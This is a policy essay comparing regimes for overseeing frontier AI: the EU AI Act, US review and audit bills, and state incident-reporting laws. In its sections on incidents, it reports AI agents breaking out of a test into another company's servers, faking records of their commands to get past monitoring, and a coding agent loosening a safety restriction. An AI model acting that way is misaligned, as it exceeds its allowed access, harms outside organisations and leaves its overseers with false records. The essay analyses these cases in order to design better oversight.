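The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models without licensing each release. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the lab must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold. The lab itself must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

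The Commission can ask for documents and, if they are not enough, examine the model or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a problem, it can require the lab to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a lab up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This system does not delay releases by default, and the training threshold covers models regardless of their capabilities. Its weakness is that the Commission may not start examining a model until customers have it. That may be acceptable for a hosted service, since the lab can still switch it off. The Commission's power is also limited to the European market, as European officials noticed in June when a decision in Washington cut off their citizens' access to Fable 5. Semafor reported that the officials were frustrated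 by this new dependence.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that would start as voluntary and later become mandatory. A voluntary start would let testers learn which tests are useful before a failed test can keep a product off the market. The move to mandatory testing would be difficult, because labs that are comfortable with a voluntary scheme have little reason to ask for its replacement. CAISI's agreements, for example, have been voluntary since 2024. Hassabis's plan would be much stronger if a statute set the date of the change at the outset.

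The table compares the other four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Models covered | Who tests | Time before release | If the reviewer is late | Who can block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI agreements | Major new models from labs that sign | CAISI | No legal minimum | The lab can release | Nobody outside the lab |
| June 2026 order | Models above a classified hacking threshold | NSA and other agencies | Up to 30 days, before trusted partners get access | The lab can release | Nobody, under the order itself |
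| American AI Security Act | Models that fit Commerce's rules | NSA | 30 days, plus up to 30 more | The lab can release | NSA, through its recommendations |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models with systemic risk | The lab, and the Commission if it investigates | None | Release does not wait | The Commission, in the EU market |

None of the American arrangements has a published standard that a lab could check its model against. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes one based on how the US government grades nuclear hazards and biological laboratories. Federal agencies would define levels of danger for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and set the safeguards required at each level. The reviewer would then determine a model's level and check whether it has the required safeguards, rather than judge whether it seems safe in general.

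### What a 60-day review would cost

Labs' main objection is delay. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index, and the median top-ranked model has held first place on it for about 49 days. A 60-day review could therefore use up a lab's entire lead, depending on which of its competitors also have to wait.

Suppose Lab A has a model ready for release on day 0, and Lab B has a better one ready on day 49.

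| Review | A releases | B releases | Days A leads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Day 0 | Day 49 | 49 |
| Both wait 60 days | Day 60 | Day 109 | 49 |
| A waits 60 days, B waits 30 | Day 60 | Day 79 | 19 |
| A waits 30 days, B waits 60 | Day 30 | Day 109 | 79 |
| Only A waits, for 60 days | Day 60 | Day 49 | 0 |

If both labs wait equally long, A's lead starts later but lasts just as long. Both labs still lose two months of sales from their newer models, and their customers lose two months of use. Unequal waits can shrink or erase a lead. The NSA could cut A's lead from 79 days to 19 by granting itself an extension for A alone. If only the leading lab had to wait 60 days, it would lose its entire lead at least half the time, because at least half of all leads last 49 days or less.

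These figures are rough because the index records when models were available, not when they were ready, and because a new model sometimes overtakes an earlier one from the same lab. Labs could also shorten the wait by submitting a nearly finished model while they complete their own tests, though the reviewer would then have to check any late changes.

A delay can hurt the public too. When Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became unavailable, allied countries lost tools they were using to defend their networks, according to Axios. This is a reason to give defenders early access, as the June order does with its trusted partners. It is also a reason to prefer reviewing models before release to recalling them afterwards, because nobody has yet built anything on an unreleased model.

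### Favouritism, capture and models out of reach

A month's difference in waiting can decide which lab leads the market, so a reviewer could greatly help its political allies. Anthropic's experience gives this worry some support. The Department of War had named the company a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security noted speculation that the June letter was part of a campaign against it. But the evidence is circumstantial, and Commerce lifted the controls in under three weeks and also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Still, because the letters are private and the framework is secret, even an honest official would find it hard to show that the government treated labs equally. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through letters to single companies when it should write rules for all of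 them.

A statute would help prevent unequal treatment, because a lab could compare its treatment with the rules and with how its rivals were treated. But the NSA director serves under the president, and could still use a vague power to make recommendations to be harder on one company than on another.

The reviewer might also come to share the industry's interests. The usual danger is that a regulator's staff hope to work for the companies they regulate. The NSA has an additional conflict because it wants to use these models. The Congressional Research Service reports that three days after signing the June order, Trump signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. The argument for keeping the NSA involved is that nobody else in government knows as much about hacking, so excluding it would make the tests worse.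 A better solution is to let the NSA run the hacking tests and give the final decision to an office that has no use for the model.

Another objection, made by The Blaze, is that pauses give Chinese developers time to steal American technology and catch up. The effect is probably smaller than this suggests, because a lab waiting to release one model can go on training the next, and a thief can steal a model from a lab's computers whether or not customers have it. The objection is stronger if the review also restricts internal use, since the lab's own researchers would then lose their best tool for a month or two. A review meant to prevent accidents inside labs would have to include that restriction.

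The United States could require foreign companies to pass a review before selling their services there. A review could do much less about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run once the weights are published. Gottheimer's other bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would keep Chinese models off government devices but would not stop private citizens from downloading them.

The August framework reportedly exempts open-source models altogether. There are practical reasons for this, including the difficulty of controlling foreign ones and the value of open models to researchers and small companies. For safety, though, the exemption is backwards, because examination before release matters most for models that nobody can withdraw afterward. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off on the evening it was told to, while the developer of an equally capable open-weight model could not have recalled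 any copies. A review limited to the most capable models would leave nearly all open developers unaffected.

### What a review would need

Labs have to know in advance whether their models need review. Michelle De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that the government has long published export thresholds for encryption and computer hardware while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could likewise publish the abilities that trigger a model review and keep the test questions secret, so that nobody can train a model to pass them. The thresholds should cover dangerous behaviour as well as dangerous knowledge, and they should apply before a lab gives a model to its whole staff or publishes its weights.

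The reviewer needs options between approval and a ban. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, uses the 18-day shutdown to make this case. Commerce took one such option on 26 June, when it let selected institutions use Mythos 5 while the talks continued. A reviewer could also approve a model with its hacking abilities blocked, or on condition that the lab monitors every agent.

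A staged release would also handle a missed deadline better than the American AI Security Act does. If the NSA ran out of time, the lab could release the model to approved partners immediately and to everyone else after, say, another 30 days. The government still could not block a model by doing nothing, but a late review would not give the whole public access to an unexamined model at once. The review period should start when the lab has handed over everything the rules require, and the government should have to give written reasons for any extension.

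Some dangers will appear only after release, so the government also needs an emergency recall power that does not depend on users' nationality. Officials who use it should have to show the lab their technical evidence within a day or two, since Anthropic spent the first night of its shutdown guessing at the reason. The order should expire after a couple of weeks unless a court extends it.

The June order gave agencies new work without new funds, and a review with 250 agents running around the clock would need computing power that the government would have to buy or borrow. If it borrows from the labs, the same rule should apply to all of them, so that no lab can bargain over its own review.

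The reviewer should publish how long each lab waited, the decision, and the general reasons for it. Rival labs would then quickly notice if one company's reviews kept taking 30 days and another's 60.

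## Outside auditors and evaluators inside the labs

A government review examines a model for a month or two around its release, while an audit examines the company that built it. The auditor asks whether the lab follows its own safety plan, whether the plan is good enough and whether the lab's public claims are true. The audit also covers models that no customer will ever use. By December 2026, a bill had been introduced in Congress that would make such audits compulsory for large American labs, though each lab would still hire its own auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI had also promised by then to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

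### What an auditor checks

Testing a model cannot reveal whether staff follow OpenAI's 30-minute limit for pausing an activity after a severe alert. An auditor could list every severe alert since the limit took effect, compare the time of each alert with the time of the pause, and question the people on duty about any case that exceeded the limit.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, divide auditing into two kinds of work. Verification means confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power a lab used to train a model. Evaluation means measuring the lab's systems and practices against a standard, which could be a law, an industry norm or the lab's own policy. Both require non-public information. The audits they propose would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, the theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

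The paper proposes that auditors study the whole organisation, because one sound part can give a false impression of the rest. A model might pass all its tests while the lab stores it on poorly protected computers or ignores its own alarms. Several of the paper's 48 authors work at METR, Apollo Research and other groups that could supply such audits, so they stand to gain from demand for them.

### An audit from scope to correction

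The auditor and the lab first agree on a scope, which sets the claims to check, the period to cover and the standard to apply. A lab can defeat an audit at this stage by keeping the scope narrow. If the scope for the 30-minute rule covered only released models, the auditor would miss alerts like those in June, which came mostly from a research model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own criteria and to widen the scope when they find something unexpected. METR did not have that freedom when it investigated the July attack.

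Next, the auditor needs access to records and people. The paper's list includes the inside of the model, the training process, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews. To protect secrets, a lab could let a few members of the audit team read sensitive files on its premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. It could also have an AI system summarise material too sensitive to share, but that system might mislead the auditor, a risk METR also faced.

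The auditor then tests the evidence, which is hard when the records are enormous. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations after OpenAI's disclosure. It found three incidents, later four, in which its Claude models had got into the systems of real organisations. Suppose an auditor checked that count by reading 5,000 transcripts at random, and each of the four incidents appeared in a single transcript. The chance of finding even one would be about 13%, because the chance of missing all four is roughly (136,000/141,000)^4. A 95% chance would require reading about 74,000. The auditor would do better to test the scan itself, for instance by hiding known incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the scan finds.

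The lab sees the draft report and can correct factual errors, but it should have no influence over the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's executives and board, and sometimes to regulators, and publishing a redacted version. OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trustees learn most of what they know from management, so an auditor's report could help by giving them a second source.

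Finally, the lab fixes the problems and the auditor checks the repairs. The paper also recommends giving every conclusion an expiry condition, because an update or a new tool can make a conclusion misleading within days. It suggests periodically reviewing things that change slowly, such as safety culture, adding reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and automatically monitoring the systems that change most often.

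### How much an audit can prove

An auditor who reads documents chosen by the lab learns less than one who searches the lab's systems. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make this difference clear to outsiders. At the first level, which they call the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the lab and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, the auditor uses more non-public information, relies less on the lab's statements and examines its risks more broadly. The third level goes further, and at the fourth the auditor can rule out significant deception by the lab.

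A first-level auditor of the 30-minute rule might check a list of alerts that OpenAI had prepared. A second-level auditor would compile the list from the original logs and interview the staff. To reach the fourth level, an auditor would have to establish that nobody had deleted an alert beforehand.

The authors recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading labs. They say the top two levels are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. So for now, even a careful audit is much better at catching mistakes and careless exaggeration than deliberate deception. Such an audit would still have caught a good deal in 2026, because OpenAI's failures before the July attack look like confusion and poor communication, which leave records that nobody has tried to hide.

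### Private regulators with a public licence

Auditors need a standard to audit against. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, sees problems with having either of the usual candidates, governments or labs, write it. Governments know too little about frontier models to write detailed technical rules, because private companies hold most of that knowledge. If the labs write the rules, private companies decide how much risk the public has to accept.

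Hadfield, of Johns Hopkins University, proposes a "regulatory market" instead. The government would choose an outcome, for example that a model must not help a terrorist group develop a biological weapon more than existing tools do. It would then license several private regulators that could show their methods achieve that outcome. Each lab would have to sign up with one of them and meet its technical requirements, or face penalties. The government would keep checking the regulators' results and could take away a licence.

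American stockbrokers have a private regulator, FINRA, which writes and enforces rules under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA has no competitors, but Hadfield wants private AI regulators to compete, so that investors will fund better ways of testing and monitoring AI, and so that the government can revoke one regulator's licence without leaving the labs unregulated.

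One objection is that labs will choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield accepts that private regulators will compete to attract labs, and she regards pressure towards cheaper, less burdensome rules as a benefit. She thinks licensing limits this pressure, because a regulator that fails to deliver the required outcome loses its licence and all its business.

That answer works when the government can measure the outcome, as when it compares crashes by self-driving cars with crashes by human drivers. It can't judge a regulator's record on catastrophes in the same way, because a lenient regulator and a strict one may both go years without a catastrophe. Suppose four labs each went five years without one, and treat these as 20 independent lab-years. By the rule of thumb used earlier for clean test runs, this would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about 15% per lab per year (3/20).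 The government would have to judge the regulators' methods directly, which takes some of the expertise that the plan was supposed to make unnecessary.

The market would also be small. If three regulators shared five or six frontier labs, officials might hesitate to revoke a licence because two labs could then need a new regulator at once. Hadfield says the law would need to ensure a market large enough for competition and let labs take their data with them when they switch regulators. She developed the idea with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the labs it would regulate.

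### The FRONTIER Act and its June draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, included a version of this idea in a 269-page discussion draft in June 2026. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the draft would have required labs with more than $500 million in annual revenue to be audited every six months. Independent verification organizations, which are private bodies licensed by CAISI, would have done the audits.

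According to a summary of the draft from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, these auditors would have been immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. Without some protection, a small auditor could face a claim far larger than its assets after a disaster, but full immunity removes a reason to be careful. Brundage and colleagues prefer a safe harbour that protects auditors only if they follow established good practice.

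In July the two representatives introduced the safety provisions as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and divides their developers by size. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue over three years and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. It must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire a third party every year to check that it has. A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire a licensed verification organization to judge whether the framework and the company's practices are adequate.

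This second audit covers internal use as well as releases, so it could apply to a research model like the main one in the July attack, if that model was big enough. The auditor reports at least every six months and sends each report to the Commerce Department and the lab at the same time, so the lab can't soften a conclusion before the government sees it. The report must also describe any significant limit the lab placed on the auditor's access.

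The test of adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss would be $10 billion, so the model would pass if the test were read literally. The people who would bear the loss might object. Two honest auditors could also disagree widely about a new model's benefits, and a lab could hire the more optimistic one.

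An auditor can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate protection. It keeps the licence if it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient correction, but the lab failed to act. This gives auditors a good reason to report problems, but it may also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness, and the lab may then find it hard to see which ones matter.

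### Suspending development

Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary can suspend a model, but an auditor cannot. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, an auditor who decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then order the lab to suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. The lab can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

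These are better terms than Anthropic received in Commerce's June letter. The bill would also make this the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could perhaps still use export law by citing a different reason, such as the danger that the model would help a foreign military.

An attack like the one on Hugging Face could be over before the 72-hour limit ran out. The bill's auditors are better suited to noticing a weakness weeks earlier, but the government has less power to act at that stage. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the verification model, welcomed the bill but wanted officials to have more ways to make a lab fix a weakness before a catastrophe is imminent. A lab that breaks the bill's ordinary rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day. One violation lasting a year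 could bring fines of up to $365 million, or about 0.3% of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in September. Fines for defying an emergency order could be ten times as high, and wilful defiance would be a crime.

Compulsory verification would also take time to begin. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large labs would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an auditor. Even if Commerce issued a licence the day its rules came out, these labs could wait about 18 months after the bill became law before hiring an auditor.

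Both large developers and safety advocates favour third-party audits, according to Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district includes much of Silicon Valley (quoted in Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). But industry support has limits. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported complaints about the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its demands for data.

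Trahan began rewriting the bill in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version adds audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. She published an outline on 19 November but had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

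The rewrite would let states keep stricter laws. The July version would have barred them from adding new audit duties for frontier developers, a clause that Trahan's office said was aimed at statutes such as Illinois's SB 315. California legislators had proposed two other approaches in 2025. SB 813, as introduced, would have let private bodies designated by the state's attorney general certify AI developers, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and let the public report their misconduct. SB 813's legal protection would attract labs without forcing them to take part, but it would also give them a reason to look for a lenient certifier. People injured by a badly certified model would then have a harder time winning in court.

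### Evaluators inside the building

In September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and committed Anthropic to giving third-party evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. An evaluator with this access is called an embedded evaluator.

The July attack shows the appeal of embedded evaluators. Unlike METR's team, an evaluator who had worked at OpenAI since the spring could have followed up the early signs before cyber tests resumed. But OpenAI's own staff had full access and still missed what those signs meant. An embedded evaluator would add most by having a different job from the staff, with no launch date to meet and enough time to investigate a strange alarm.

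Working inside a company also makes it harder for evaluators to stay independent, because they eat lunch with the people they examine and may want a job there later. American bank regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks, but those examiners work for the government and the bank can't remove them, whereas a lab that has only promised evaluators access can withdraw it.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but said the details still had to be worked out. Those details include who pays the evaluators, whether they can publish without permission and what happens when they object to a decision. The commitments were to give access, not the power to stop a training run. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a contract to give an outsider that power, and note that banking supervision also began as an agreement among banks before statutes made it binding.

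The White House accord that leaders of several labs signed in September has a similar weakness. Because it is voluntary, an auditor working under it has only the powers the company grants.

### Who pays, who chooses and who can stop a lab

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | Who publishes or receives the findings | Who can stop the lab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's July investigation | No fee, but OpenAI gave free use of its models | OpenAI invited METR | METR publishes, after OpenAI removes non-public information | Nobody outside OpenAI |
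| FRONTIER Act, yearly compliance audit | The lab | The lab | The lab publishes a redacted report | A court, if an attorney general sues |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verification | The lab | The lab, from licensed organizations | Commerce and the lab receive each report together | The Commerce Secretary, if catastrophe is imminent |
| Hadfield's regulatory market | The lab | The lab, from licensed regulators | The government can demand reports from the regulator | The government, through penalties on labs without a regulator in good standing |

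In every row of the table, the lab chooses its own auditor or evaluator. The FRONTIER Act bars the compliance auditor and the lab from holding a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. These rules prevent crude corruption, but the auditor still wants to be hired again next year.

Auditors will have a strong incentive to keep each client because there are so few labs. Suppose an auditor earns $20 million a year from one lab and would lose a licence worth $100 million if it were caught being lenient. If the chance of getting caught is 5%, leniency has an expected cost of $5 million, far less than the income it protects. The chance would have to exceed 20% before honesty made more financial sense. These numbers are invented, and many auditors would be honest anyway, but they show why a threat to revoke licences must be backed by regular inspections.

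In 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and its misleading accounts came to light, Congress created a board to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The board reduced auditors' conflict of interest but did not end it, because companies still pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards.

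Government employees could do all the work instead. They would have no client to please, but there are too few of them. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that the June draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. To count as very large under the July bill, a lab must spend at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, so CAISI's annual budget would be about 3% of the smallest such lab's average annual spending. Private auditors can charge the labs enough to hire people the government can't afford.

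If the government did all the checking, it would also control what everyone else could learn about models that its own agencies want to use. Private auditors give Congress, courts and the public a separate source of information. The FRONTIER Act only partly protects their independence, because the Commerce Secretary appoints the official who grants and revokes their licences. An auditor that criticised a politically favoured lab might fear losing its licence. The bill requires procedures for expert panels to advise on licensing, and requiring the official to publish the panels' advice would help.

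On balance, private auditors inspected by the government seem better than either private auditors or the government working alone. Letting labs choose their auditors is the weakest part of the current proposals, and Congress could change it and keep the rest.

### What auditing would need

Labs should pay for audits without choosing the auditor. The FRONTIER Act already requires large developers to pay registration fees to the government, and Congress could collect audit fees in the same way. The Commerce Department, or preferably a body with some independence from the Secretary, could then assign each lab a licensed auditor for a fixed term of perhaps four years. The lab could object to a real conflict of interest, such as an auditor who also advises a rival. Brundage and colleagues would also impose a waiting period on people moving between labs and auditors.

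An inspector should repeat part of each auditor's work every year. The inspector could give two auditors the same records and see whether they find the same problems, or plant a fault and see whether anyone reports it. These checks would measure the quality of audits without waiting for a disaster.

The standard also has to be more specific than a comparison of benefits and risks. The government could require labs to show, for example, that they can find and shut down every copy of a model within an hour. Auditors could test that by asking for a drill. For dangers that nobody knows how to measure, the law could require a particular safeguard until better methods exist.

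Auditors need a way to slow a lab down before an emergency. A serious finding could trigger a hold. Until the lab corrected the problem, it could not give the model to more users, staff or agents, or restart a test that had gone wrong. To protect the lab from an overcautious auditor, the hold could end after two weeks unless the Commerce Department extended it, and the lab could appeal at once. An embedded evaluator could have the same power under a contract while Congress debates the bill.

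Compulsory audits would also require enough auditors. Only a few groups can test frontier models today, and they would also have to inspect security, training, governance and staff conduct. The FRONTIER Act lets auditors subcontract specialised parts of the work while remaining responsible for all of it, which should help smaller groups take part. Congress could start with one or two full audits of the largest labs, pay for the research that the higher assurance levels require, and extend the requirement to other labs as more auditors qualify.

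## Oversight by legislatures

A legislature can require outside audits, and it can also oversee labs directly. Its committees can demand documents and question executives in public without a new law. A new law can require labs to report accidents, protect employees who reveal dangers, and let an official shut down a model in an emergency. The legislature also decides whether agencies get enough money to do this work. By early December 2026, California had a reporting law in force, and New York's was due to take effect a month later. Congress had questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, but it had not made outside audits compulsory or passed a comprehensive AI law.

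### An incident report in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, sets reporting rules for any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and adds duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue.

A lab that discovers a "critical safety incident" has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the lab must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report to the Office includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

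The office must review the report and may then send it to the Legislature, the governor or the federal government. The statute doesn't require officials to send it, although CalMatters (2025) described legislators as receiving these reports. The public can't get them through a records request. Legislators are guaranteed only a yearly summary, starting in 2027, that leaves out the labs' names, so a committee could wait a year to hear of an incident and still not know which lab to question.

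SB 53 lists four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

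Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" (Mission Local, 2026). Arnold and Llerena had been less certain in July. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), they thought the attack might count as deception, but that the link to a catastrophe would be hard to establish. They noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

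METR answered part of that question 16 days after the hearing. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successfully faked records of the agents' commands, though METR described the faking as small-scale. California therefore answered before the best evidence of deception was public. Even with that evidence, the link to a catastrophe could still be disputed.

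A report filed after the attack would have given the state little information that OpenAI didn't soon publish anyway. A report in the spring could have been more useful. OpenAI staff saw some of the activity on the agents' message board around 26 May. If that had counted as an incident, the report would have been due by about 10 June, a month before the break-in. Officials could then at least have asked what the company was doing about the message board.

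The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any lab was complying with SB 53. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI disputed the accusation. Only the attorney general's office can sue for the law's fines, and it would not tell Fortune (2026) whether it was investigating.

### New York's version

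The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same size thresholds and definition of an incident as California's law, but gives labs only 72 hours to report one. The 72 hours start when a lab determines that an incident has happened, or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has.

Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The large labs pay its costs, which should make it harder for a later legislature to underfund it. By contrast, SB 53's plan for a public computing cluster has no effect until legislators vote to fund it.

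Starting in 2028, New York's office will send a yearly report to legislative leaders and to the senior members of both parties on two named committees. Naming the recipients makes it clearer who is responsible for asking questions. The office can also write rules requiring labs to provide more information, including after an incident.

California and New York both require large labs to send summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The New York office that receives these summaries is allowed to share them with other government bodies. California's clause on sharing reports doesn't mention the summaries, so legislators there may never see the documents most relevant to unreleased models.

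### Employees who report a danger

SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers, because an agency learns little if a lab stays silent. A lab can't punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their firing, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

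Large labs must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to each person who reports through it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. Directors would then get at least some information that managers had not selected.

These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who trains models and notices something alarming might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees, including when they testify to a public inquiry, but only if they have reason to believe that someone has broken a law, and a dangerous experiment may be legal. SB 53's list of protected recipients also omits state legislators, so even a safety researcher would take a risk by reporting such an experiment directly to Bauer-Kahan's committee.

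The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. In Congress, a broad AI bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would protect people who report AI safety risks, according to CNBC.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on emergency shutdowns. Lieu argued that emergencies are "the wrong time to invent procedure" and that officials need intermediate options between doing nothing and a complete shutdown.

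The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would need the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down, and they would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days.

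After an incident, the Homeland Security Secretary could order the lab to take any of these steps, but would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The response would have to be proportionate, so an order might suspend only a few accounts. The lab would preserve the model's weights and activity records, the department would verify that the lab had obeyed, and the Homeland Security Secretary would report to Congress.

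A lab would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and a request left unanswered for five days would count as refused. The lab could also go to a federal appeals court. The request would not suspend the order. Unlike an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, the order would have no expiry date.

The bill's definition of an incident may be too narrow. It excludes events during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to expose a system's flaws) and other structured testing. Asianet Newsable reported that the sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason for the bill. That attack grew out of a structured test, so the exclusion might cover it. The government could argue that the agents left the test when they entered another company's servers, but OpenAI's lawyers could dispute this, which would take up time in an emergency.

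The definition of an incident may be too broad for events that happen outside testing. It includes any case in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, even if nobody is harmed. A coding agent that loosened a safety restriction without permission could trigger a report and, in theory, a federal order. The bill would let the Secretary update the definitions of a covered company and a covered system, but not the definition of an incident.

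### Would the fines deter a lab?

The bill sets an ordinary fine of up to $2 million a day and a fine of up to $20 million a day for violating the rules on emergency orders. A lab that earns $65 billion a year takes in about $178 million a day. The table shows how long the lab would take to earn enough to pay each fine.

| Violation | Maximum fine | Time to take in that amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
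| Failing to report, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| Failing to report again, RAISE Act | $3 million per violation | 24 minutes |
| Ordinary violation, AI Kill Switch Act | $2 million a day | 16 minutes |
| Defying an order, AI Kill Switch Act | $20 million a day | 2.7 hours |

A small fine may be enough to make labs file routine reports, which take little work. It's a weaker deterrent when reporting could lose a lab money. Suppose a lab expects a new model to earn $10 million a day and fears that reporting an incident would delay the release by a month. Staying silent would protect $300 million in sales, or 300 times California's maximum fine.

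A lab could also profit from defying a shutdown order. If the order stopped a model that brought in half of the lab's revenue, the lab would lose $89 million in sales a day. Even if only a quarter of that were profit, obeying would cost about $22 million a day, slightly more than the maximum fine.

The lab's leaders would have other reasons to obey. The Secretary could ask the attorney general to take the company to court, and a public fight with the government could drive away customers. A fine of $20 million a day is probably enough to punish a slow response, but the threat of a court order would have to deter outright defiance. The European Union's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover would be $1.95 billion for this lab, an amount the bill's larger fine would reach after 98 days.

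### Letters and hearings after the attack

After the attack, members of Congress relied mainly on requests. House members asked OpenAI for its internal incident logs by 24 August, and it provided some of them a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

On 9 September Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation with a letter to Sam Altman. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reported that Hawley asked 16 questions and requested answers and documents by 1 October. He asked why OpenAI had continued testing after seeing signs of trouble, and requested a list of every time its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system.

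A Senate committee can ask about OpenAI's mistakes as well as its agents' behaviour because, unlike METR, it has not agreed to avoid examining the company's safeguards or internal inquiry. AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded publicly by pointing to its own investigation and detailed report.

Mother Jones called the Senate inquiry a mild concession to public opposition and expected OpenAI to resist. The inquiry may be more useful than that suggests, because precise questions on the record make an evasive answer easier to spot. But a letter can only request an answer. To compel one, a committee needs a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. If a company defies a subpoena, the House or Senate can refer it for prosecution, but the Justice Department answers to the president and may decline. Suing to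 enforce the subpoena instead can take months or years.

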